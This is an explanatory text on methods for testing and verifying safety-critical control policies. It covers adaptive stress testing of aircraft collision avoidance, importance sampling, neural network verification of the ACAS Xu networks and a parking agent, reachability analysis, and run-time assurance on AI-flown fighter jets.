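The rewards and penalties have to be on suitable scales. If R_E were 0 and distance were in nautical miles, the steady path would score about −0.5 and the slight turns −4.9. The learner would then choose a probable encounter in which nothing goes wrong. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids this for ACAS X by setting an infinite penalty for ending without a failure.

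For ACAS X, the disturbances were the manoeuvres that pilots make on their own initiative, with probabilities from the radar-based encounter model. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see, so the learner chose the *seeds* of the simulator's random number generator, the integers that determine which random values it produces. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, tried many sequences of seeds and spent more time extending the promising ones.

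### Near collisions in ACAS X and TCAS

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting situations and found a near collision in 18 of them. Ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time. The team chose starts that were likely to lead to trouble and then looked for the worst continuation, so 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. Where the search found nothing, the team could not tell whether ACAS X was safe from that start or the search had missed a failure.

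Most of the near collisions had more than one cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded to the advice. That pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. In another, one aircraft was turning unusually fast while the other was descending unusually fast. In several others, a pilot flew against the advice during the response delay before obeying it. The team judged many of these combinations extremely rare in practice.

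Searches with three aircraft found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting points. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this fault. It is very rare, but the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it because it came from the system's design rather than from erratic flying.

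The team also ran a *differential* search for encounters that one system handles and the other does not. It ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the learner for a near collision in the first and a wide pass in the second. The search used 2,700 starts and kept the ten best paths for each.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
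| Starts they came from | 10 | 22 |

The number of starts is a better comparison than the 39% difference in paths that Lee and colleagues emphasise, because several paths from one start may be nearly identical. If the systems were equally good, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the split is modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. The much larger random tests are stronger evidence.

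The differential search is more useful for showing where ACAS X does worse than TCAS. ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alerts by alerting later than TCAS, but the later alert can leave too little time when aircraft approach each other at high vertical rates. TCAS, however, sometimes reversed its advice just as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, and in one encounter they crossed three times before the near collision.

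### Where to stop making the test harder

Almost any system fails if the scenario is harsh enough, so a worst-case test needs a *plausibility limit*, which excludes scenarios too improbable to count against the system. As an example of an unavoidable failure, Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment.

The limit also affects design. ACAS X could give advice earlier in case a level aircraft suddenly dives, but it would then interrupt many more flights in which no aircraft dives. A system designed to handle every imaginable scenario would be overcautious, like Cone and colleagues' networks.

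A tester can search for the most harmful scenario whose probability is above a limit, or, as in adaptive stress testing, for the most probable scenario that counts as a failure. The second method ignores how bad the failure is. If one failure kills two people and occurs once in a million encounters, and another kills 300 and occurs once in 50 million, adaptive stress testing would return the first, even though the second causes three times as many expected deaths (6 per million encounters against 2). A tester can correct for this by running a separate search for each class of harm, with a stricter probability limit for the worse classes.

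The size of the fleet gives a basis for the limit. The radar data contain about 0.02 encounters per flight hour, so a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year for 20 years would have about 4 million encounters. To keep the chance of meeting any excluded scenario below 1% over that period, all the excluded scenarios together must have a probability below

0.01 / 4,000,000 = 2.5 in a billion per encounter.

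The limit has to apply to all the kinds of scenario together, because if the tester applied it to 1,000 kinds one at a time, and each was just below it, the fleet should expect to meet about ten of them.

The scores from adaptive stress testing cannot be compared directly with such a limit. For the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Any exact sequence of continuous manoeuvres has a tiny chance of occurring, even that of an ordinary safe flight. The comparison requires the total probability of all the similar sequences that also end in failure. One kind of failure might have a single path with a probability of 1 in a million, while another has 500 paths with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The second kind is 50 times as likely, but the search would return the first.

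The score also leaves out the probability of the starting situation. In one near collision, the aircraft started out flying apart but turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether real aircraft would ever get into that position.

### The probability model is weakest where it matters most

A plausibility limit depends on the probabilities of very rare events, and those are the ones for which there is least data.

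When Kochenderfer and colleagues cleaned the radar tracks for the encounter model, they removed points that implied a vertical rate above 5,000 feet per minute, and the model never generates a higher one. This is a sensible way to remove radar errors, but it also removes data from any aircraft that really climbed that fast. No search based on this model could find a failure that requires a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, however common such climbs became.

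The probabilities of some other rare events come from the method rather than the traffic. In the lowest altitude band, the data contain 6,306 one-second steps that began with an aircraft descending at more than 3,000 feet per minute. A second later, the aircraft was still descending that fast in 6,006 of them and had moved to the next slower range in the other 300. The method adds one to the count for each of the nine ranges to avoid probabilities of zero. A jump straight from a steep descent to a target climb of more than 3,000 feet per minute therefore has a probability of 1 in 6,315, although the data contain no such jump. In the next altitude band, which had 18,708 such steps, the same jump has a probability of 1 in 18,717. The jump is about three times as likely in the lowest band only because there were fewer data there. An adversarial search may well use such jumps, and its score for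 them would mean very little.

The model of the pilots matters even more. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, every pilot obeyed the advice after a fixed delay. The chance that a pilot would keep following a controller instead, as happened at Überlingen, was therefore zero, so the search could not have found that accident. The simulated sensors also had no noise. But the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots look for nearby traffic, so sudden dives are probably rarer than the model suggests.

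Small assumptions about persistence have large effects too. Adaptive stress testing treats the disturbances at successive steps as independent once the state is known. Suppose that a pilot has a 1% chance of flying the wrong way in any given second. If the seconds are independent, the chance of doing so for ten seconds in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which any limit would exclude. But a confused pilot tends to stay confused. If the chance of continuing is 90% a second, the probability is

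0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004,

or 1 in 260. The state has to record the confusion, or the model will give the first answer.

Testers can repeat the search with several defensible probability models, such as one in which some pilots ignore advice and one that allows steeper climbs. A failure should stay on the list if it is plausible under any of them. Some severe tests are also worth keeping however unlikely they are under any model, as ACAS X's developers did when they kept the old stress tests with parameters outside the range of the radar data.

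### From found failures to a failure rate

*Importance sampling* can turn the results of a deliberately dangerous set of tests into a failure rate. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that contains many dangerous ones, then weights each failure by how common that scenario really is:

P_fail ≈ (1/N) · Σ 1{xᵢ fails} · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, p the distribution in expected use, and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

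Take the hypothetical policy that fails in half of all steep climbs and nowhere else. Steep climbs make up 2% of encounters, but the tester makes them 50% of a set of 10,000. About 2,500 encounters fail. Each has a weight of 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, so the estimate is

2,500 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 1%,

which is correct. The 95% margin is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 10,000 ordinary encounters. To get the same precision from ordinary encounters, the tester would need about 33 times as many.

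Kochenderfer and colleagues recommend the same technique for collision avoidance. In most encounters drawn from their model, the aircraft pass at a safe distance, so they suggest redrawing the miss distances so that 95% of pairs pass within 500 feet horizontally. About 17% of encounters would then be near collisions without a collision avoidance system, and the weights restore the true proportions.

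Adaptive stress testing can supply the distribution q. Once it has found a failure, the tester draws many similar scenarios and weights the ones that fail. The *cross-entropy method* can then refine q. It draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that used both techniques to reach rare events faster in studies of aircraft collisions and automated vehicles.

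The danger is that q covers only the kinds of failure the search found. If those kinds occur twice in a million encounters and an undiscovered kind occurs ten times in a million, importance sampling around the known kinds will give an estimate of two in a million with a small margin of error, and nothing in the result will show that the estimate is too low.

A tester can guard against this by also running ordinary random encounters and counting any failure of a different kind. By the zero-failure rule from the delivery vehicle, 300,000 random encounters without one would show with 95% confidence that all the other kinds together occur fewer than ten times in a million. The tester could then claim a failure rate of about 12 in a million. Most of that figure is an allowance for failures nobody has seen, which only more random tests or a proof could reduce. Further searching would only make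 the remaining 2 or so in a million more precise.

All these rates also depend on p. Importance sampling corrects for the distortion the tester introduced on purpose, but not for errors in the encounter model. If the model makes steep climbs half as common as they really are, the estimate for the hypothetical policy will be half the true rate, however many runs the tester does.

### The same tests for learned policies

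Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance, but no knowledge of how the tested system works, so it can test a neural network as easily as a lookup table. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that applied it to automated cars, with deep RL as the search algorithm.

Uesato and colleagues combined search with importance sampling for learned policies. Their failure predictor, which INDAGO later built on, can be used both to find failures and to estimate the failure rate. The method selects starting conditions more often if the predictor rates them as dangerous, then weights the results to correct for this. This can save a great deal of simulation for a policy that fails as rarely as their simulated humanoid, but the saving depends on the predictor. If the predictor rates a dangerous start as safe, the method will rarely select that start and will usually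 underestimate the failure rate.

The differential search may be the most useful of these tools for RL, because developers retrain policies often. Running the old and new policies side by side and searching for encounters that only the new one fails would be a much harder test than repeating the old test set. A Level B applicant under the Delft proposal could use the search to check that an extended policy still behaves as before. Developers could also use it to compare a network like Cone and colleagues' with the ACAS Xu table it might replace, and find which encounters account for the network's higher rate of near collisions.

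## Collision-avoidance networks and a parking agent: proofs about untested states

Random tests and directed searches run the policy on one situation at a time, so they always leave some states untested. A mathematical proof can cover a whole region of states without running the policy on any of them, because a trained network is a fixed formula. For example, if a formula multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by three and adds two, we can tell that the result lies between 2 and 5 without trying every number.

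### A network small enough to check by hand

A *property* for such a proof has two parts: an input region X and a set F of forbidden outputs. A network N satisfies the property if

there is no x in X for which N(x) is in F.

A program called a solver looks for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every state in X, including the infinitely many untested states.

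Many networks consist of *ReLU* nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the node is active) or zero otherwise (the node is inactive), written as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once the solver has fixed which nodes are active, the whole network is a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, demonstrate their solver on a network with one input x and two ReLU nodes. Their equations give the output

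y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

(They describe the output as equal to the input, but under these equations that is true only when x is not negative.) Suppose that X runs from −1 to 1 and that any output above 1.5 is forbidden.

The quick method is to bound each node separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This does not rule out values above 1.5. The bound is loose because it allows both nodes to reach 1 at once, which cannot happen.

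Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

- If x is 0 or more, the second node outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is 0 or less, the first node outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The property therefore holds for every x in the region. If the forbidden outputs had started at 0.5, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive nodes, so a solver has to avoid most of the splits. Reluplex starts from values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, which often shows whether other nodes are active or inactive. In the collision avoidance networks below, splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to determine the rest. The worst case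 is still very slow because the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Its lookup table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. They were trained without RL, but each one maps a state to an action, so a solver can analyze it like an RL policy.

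There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

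Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on many networks and six on a single network each.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
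| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The expected advice throughout one region each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts. The refutation of property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

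The team later judged the 35 refutations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. This may well be harmless, but an applicant who excuses a failed property after seeing the result has much weaker evidence than one who wrote the exception into the property beforehand.

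The regions are also small. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and speeds near the top of the range. This is about one part in 40 million of the full input range. Property 7 covers the full range, but the attempt to prove it timed out. Most of the input range consists of harmless encounters, so a region's volume is a poor measure of its importance. Even so, 42 proofs of property 3 leave nearly all states uncovered.

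Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved that the advice stays the same in a small box around a chosen state. Such a proof could supply the tolerance that an applicant would need under the Delft rule, which limits use to tested combinations. The applicant would no longer have to assume that nearby states behave like the tested one. Proofs for larger boxes take far longer. For one state, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by 0.1.

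### Current solvers on the same benchmark

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition for solvers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition with published results. Solvers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 cases, and have 116 seconds for each. The whole set therefore takes at most six hours. Reluplex needed about ten days for the 166 cases it settled, including an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1. Much of the difference comes from better algorithms, but hardware has also improved, and a solver may run out of time on some cases before settling them.

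Seven solvers ran on these networks. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases across 16 benchmarks with no recorded wrong answer. It uses a graphics processor to compute bounds and splits a case only when the bounds are too loose. The ACAS Xu networks may have become too easy for such tools. One team entered a program that rewrites existing cases, including some from ACAS Xu, to make them harder to prove without changing the network's outputs.

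Among the other solvers, SobolBox, which samples the region instead of analysing it, gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT gave 5 and CORA gave 2. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437, CORA's to 20 and NeuralSAT's to 17. Rounding also leaves Reluplex's proofs without a strict guarantee, as its developers acknowledge.

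An applicant can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" never comes within a small margin of the lowest. Running two unrelated solvers also helps, though both can be wrong. The organisers usually discover a false proof only when another solver finds a counterexample, so an error that all the solvers share would go unnoticed. A better remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every solver to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

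Large networks are also still hard to verify. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. For networks that take images, the input regions checked are often tiny. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, joins the controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values for changes in the surroundings. A proof can then cover a useful range of positions, but only for images that the generator can produce.

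### A parking agent checked at three points

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues from the University of Genoa, Universidad Carlos III in Madrid and Audi tested a policy that did come from RL. They used Marabou, a later solver from several of the researchers behind Reluplex. The policy parks a simulated Audi e-tron and succeeds in 96% of attempts. Five times a second, it receives the last five sets of readings from a 61-beam laser scanner, along with some signals from the car, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

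The team chose three situations with a risk of collision and defined two forbidden outputs for each.

| Situation | Forbidden outputs, all with the brake at 0.01 or less |
|---|---|
| A. Cars on both sides of the parking space | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, steering at least 0.75 to the left, or the same to the right |
| B. A car behind | Reverse, with throttle from 0.05 to 0.5, or with throttle of at least 0.75 |
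| C. Two cars on the left | Throttle at least 0.25, steering at least 0.75 to the left going forward, or to the right in reverse |

In the Marabou check, the policy produced none of the six. This is much weaker evidence than the ACAS Xu proofs, because each situation was a single set of readings, recorded during an episode in which the car parked successfully, rather than a range of inputs. For a single input, running the network once gives the same answer as a solver, so the check covered no untested states. Bellotti and colleagues leave input ranges to future work.

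The list of forbidden outputs also has gaps, and a solver checks only the outputs on the list. In situation B, a policy that reversed towards the car behind with a throttle of 0.6 would pass both checks, and so would one that used full throttle with the brake at 0.02. The team set the limits by trial in the simulator, which is reasonable for a first study, but a safety case would need a reason for each limit, such as the throttle at which the car can no longer stop in time.

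Bellotti and colleagues then disturbed the laser readings and ran 1,000 checks at each noise level. With random errors, the policy accelerated hard to the left between the parked cars in 11% of cases. As the noise increased further, such failures usually became rarer because the car more often stayed where it was. The team suggests that heavy penalties for collisions taught the policy to move only when it was safe. Standing still is a good response in a car park, where the driver can take over, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

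Each of the 1,000 checks again used a single input, so together they amount to a random test. A proof would instead cover a range for each reading, such as all values within 5 centimetres of the recorded distance for each of the 61 beams in all five sets. These ranges form a region with 305 dimensions, and random samples would hardly ever come close to its corners, where all the errors are at their largest. Bellotti and colleagues report that Liu, Cofer and Osipychev had earlier used Marabou with input ranges, rather than single inputs, on a collision avoidance network trained by RL, checking six situations with mixed results.

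### Acceptable advice can still end in a collision

The properties above each concern a single decision, but a policy can steer into danger through a series of decisions that are each allowed. Suppose a proof shows that a network never advises "clear of conflict" while an intruder approaches head-on. The network could still alternate every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. The aircraft would then fly almost straight at the intruder, even though the network never gave the forbidden output.

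Property 3 also applies very late in the encounter. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet away they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same altitude, a near collision follows no matter what the network advises, and only the advice it gave half a minute earlier matters.

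Researchers have since checked the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), cited in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), states its result in its title. Its method works backwards from dangerous states to the states that lead to them. Even if all 130 proofs from 2017 are correct, the networks could still be unsafe, because the proofs concern single decisions.

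### Following a region through time

*Reachability analysis* extends a proof to several steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, combines the policy π and the model f of the system into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which gives the next state. The analysis starts with a set X₀ of possible starting states and repeatedly computes a set that contains every possible successor:

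X̂ₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(X̂ₜ)

If none of these sets includes a collision, no episode from X₀ can end in one within the steps computed. Computing the sets exactly is intractable for a neural network controlling a nonlinear system, so the computed sets usually have to be larger than the true ones. An overlap with the dangerous states may therefore be a false alarm.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose that a drone starts up to 1 metre to the left or right of its path, and that its policy halves the distance at every step. After ten steps, the drone is within a millimetre of the path. A simple analysis that records only a range for each quantity puts the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum, the new position, lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows even though the drone always moves towards the path. After ten steps, it extends 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, metres to each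 side.

The analysis treated the correction as independent of the position, the same mistake as in the quick bound on the two-node network. Better methods track the dependence. Another remedy is to split the starting range into pieces and analyse each one separately. With 100 pieces, the computed distance after ten steps falls to about 0.6 metres. But a drone with six state variables, each split into 100 pieces, would need 100⁶, or a trillion, separate analyses.

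### A guaranteed minimum reward

Reachability analysis needs a model of the system, and RL is often used where nobody has one. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, train a model alongside the policy. Their method, CAROL, uses this model to calculate the lowest total reward the policy can get when its sensors are wrong by up to a fixed amount. Training then favours policies with a high guaranteed minimum.

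They illustrate the calculation with a system that starts in state 1. The policy's action equals the state it observes, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. The reward and the next state both equal the true state plus the action. Leaving out random noise that averages to zero, two steps give these ranges:

| | True state | Observed state and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
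| Step 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total lies between 4 and 8, compared with 6 when the sensor is right. No sequence of sensor errors within the limit can reduce the expected total below 4.

On simulated robots, the guarantees held only for short runs. CAROL could not give a good minimum for a four-legged robot once the run reached 10 steps, or for a running robot called HalfCheetah once it reached 20. Episodes in these tasks normally last up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues also had to certify against sensor errors of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than those used in training.

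The model adds an uncertainty of its own. The true worst-case reward can be lower than the calculated one by an amount proportional to

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ,

where δ is the chance that the model is wrong by more than a stated margin at one step, and T is the number of steps. In the experiments, δ was 10%. The expression is then 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20, so the correction approaches its full size within a very short run.

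Yang and colleagues could not measure the model's largest error over all states and actions, so they estimated it from states that random policies visited. A trained policy visits different states. For example, a robot that has learned to run reaches speeds that a robot moving at random never does, and the model may be much less accurate at those speeds. The guarantee therefore depends on an error estimate that, like other test results, may not hold for untested states.

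CAROL still produced more robust policies in ordinary tests. When an attacker disturbed the four-legged robot's sensors, the average reward of a policy trained without CAROL's extra term fell from 4,052 to 406. With the term, it fell only from 5,697 to 5,362. These test results over whole episodes are not guarantees, but they suggest that training for a proof that covers only part of an episode can improve robustness well beyond that part. A high minimum reward indicates safety only if the reward penalises dangerous behaviour heavily enough.

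### Closed-loop proofs in 2025 and 2026

*Closed-loop* proofs, which cover a policy together with the system it controls, are still far less developed than proofs about networks alone. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the benchmarks as limited to fairly simple equations of motion and says that large networks must be reduced before the tools can handle them. In the latest results it cites, no tool could verify a spacecraft-docking benchmark.

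*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) attributes the difficulty to how existing methods combine the network with the equations of motion. Some encode both in the same form, and so cannot use the fast methods developed for networks. Others analyse them separately, which works for larger networks but makes it hard to reason about both together. The paper proposes a single framework for proofs with and without the loop, and its central question is whether such a framework can scale. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds a similar trade-off across verification methods for RL, between the strength of a guarantee and the range of properties it can express, and adds that proofs are becoming harder to obtain as policies grow larger and more complex.

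A different approach avoids following the system step by step. The developers choose a set S of states and prove two things:

1. Every state in S meets the safety requirement.
2. From every state in S, the policy's action leads to another state in S.

An episode that starts in S can then never leave it. The solver only has to check one step, so the excess does not build up. One benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues consists of such proofs for nine control tasks. Its input region is the entire bounded state space, far more than property 3 covers. But the tasks have only two to six state variables, and someone has to find a suitable S first. If S is too small, it leaves out many states that the system will encounter in use.

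For two aircraft, S might contain every state from which the policy's advice can still keep them apart. The second condition would have to hold for every turn the intruder might make and every delay in the pilot's response, so the proof must assume limits on both. If a real pilot takes longer to respond than the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies.

### Covering a declared range with proofs

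An applicant could divide the declared operating range into boxes and try to prove a property on each. With one box for each of the 1.28 billion cells for two aircraft, and one second per proof, this would take about 41 years on one machine, or 15 days on 1,000. The solver can instead start with a few large boxes and divide only those where it can neither prove nor disprove the property, so it spends most of its time near the boundaries where the advice changes.

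The result is more informative than a coverage score because each box is proved safe, shown unsafe by a counterexample, or left undecided. A box proved safe contains no failures of the kind checked, however rare. The undecided boxes identify the states that need more tests, a better solver or a restriction on use.

Retraining also weakens this kind of evidence less than it weakened the delivery drone's wind tests. Developers can train on a solver's counterexamples and then try to prove the same property for the new network. If the proof succeeds, it covers the whole region, even though the developers knew the property in advance.

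Even a complete set of proofs does not rule out failure in three kinds of untested state. The first is any state outside the declared range. The second is a state inside the range where the system breaks a requirement nobody wrote down, like the reversing car with a throttle of 0.6. The third arises when the description of the world is wrong. If a tracker reports an intruder at 3,000 feet when it is at 1,600, the network receives an input from a different box, and the proof for 1,600 feet does not apply. The applicant can include sensor errors in the region, as the aviation operating ranges do, but only up to a declared size. Tests on real sensors and aircraft have to show that the errors stay within that limit.

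## AI-flown fighter aircraft: safeguards for states nobody tested

Neither tests nor proofs cover every state, so engineers also add safeguards that act while the system is running. Fighter aircraft are a demanding example because learned policies have flown them with people on board.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The US defence research agency DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes this first stage, a contest in which teams' programs flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights against DARPA's programs, other finalists' programs and expert human pilots. The paper's own entry had separate policies, trained with RL for different parts of a fight, and switched between them as the fight went on.

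In December 2022, the developers loaded their software into the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, and flew it repeatedly over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports that by September 2023 they had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning.

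According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Two pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit, ready to take over. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were little more than a second apart. That is hardly enough time for a pilot to notice a wrong turn and correct it, so the flights also relied on limits. FLYING Magazine reports that the AI followed all the training rules, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's automatic safety trip system let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

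The flights show that such a policy can control a real fighter, but not how often it would fail. Even if the same policy had made all 21 flights without a failure, its failure rate could be as high as 13% per flight. But the software kept changing, so most versions could have flown only a few times.

These were military test flights. A military flight-test clearance, which is not a civil certificate, lets a trained crew fly a particular aircraft within agreed limits to find out how it behaves.

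### Centaur in the Gripen E

Saab (2025) announced three military test flights of its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* cites Helsing's website as saying that Centaur learned by RL. According to *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), the agent practised against itself in a simulator for what Helsing considers the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience. That figure describes training, not testing. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and after millions of games it still had a weakness that amateurs can exploit.

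The flights took place between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot on board. Centaur manoeuvred for long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab says the team varied the aircraft's starting distance, speed and angle, and switched off some of the command data. Varying these conditions is a useful test of robustness, but three flights cannot cover many combinations of them.

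Accounts differ on how much control Centaur had. Saab says the aircraft handed control to Centaur. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two flights used a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third. If so, the pilot could have refused a bad command, and the third flight is weaker evidence about what Centaur would do alone.

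### How run-time assurance works

*Run-time assurance* is a safeguard that lets a policy act freely until its next action would make a safe recovery impossible. F-16s already have such a system for human pilots. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The same method works for a learned policy:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state that the action would lead to.
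3. From that state, it simulates a *backup manoeuvre*, such as a pull-up, and checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits.
4. If it would, the policy's action goes ahead. If not, a simple backup controller takes over and flies the manoeuvre at once.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express the check as a margin:

m(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

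Here x is a state, and φ(θ, x) is the state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, which lasts T seconds. The function h gives the distance to the nearest limit and is negative beyond it. The function h_b gives the distance to the boundary of a smaller region, in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely, and is negative outside that region. The *safe set* contains every state for which m(x) is zero or more.

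The monitor calculates the margin for the aircraft's current state, so the check works even in states that no test covered. Nobody has to list the safe set in advance.

### A worked example: a floor at 5,000 feet

Suppose that an aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet. The backup controller needs one second to take over, and then reduces the rate of descent by 50 feet per second every second. From a descent rate of v feet per second, the aircraft loses

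v · 1 + v² / (2 · 50)

feet before it levels out. At 200 feet per second, the recovery takes five seconds and 600 feet. At 300 feet per second, it takes seven seconds and 1,200 feet, so a descent that is half as fast again needs twice the height.

The monitor checks one action a second. The aircraft is already descending at 200 feet per second.

| Altitude now | Proposed action for the next second | Lowest altitude if recovery starts afterwards | Decision |
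|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | Keep descending at 200 | 5,200 feet | Allow |
| 5,800 feet | Keep descending at 200 | 5,000 feet | Allow |
| 5,700 feet | Keep descending at 200 | 4,900 feet | Recover now, levelling out at 5,100 |
| 6,000 feet | Steepen from 200 to 300 | 4,550 feet | Recover now, levelling out at 5,400 |

The first and last rows start from the same state, but only one of the two actions is safe. A fixed alarm at 5,800 feet would have allowed both.

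### Fourteen tests with a pilot trying to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested a system called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, not an RL policy, and the pilot tried to exceed the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

Guardrails does not switch abruptly to the backup. It mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−β · m) inside the safe set

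The number β sets how early the backup takes effect. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have a 5% share at a margin of 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero.

Over five flights and 14 tests, Guardrails kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of forbidden airspace. The team counts every test as a success, although the load on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft overshot because its controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model.

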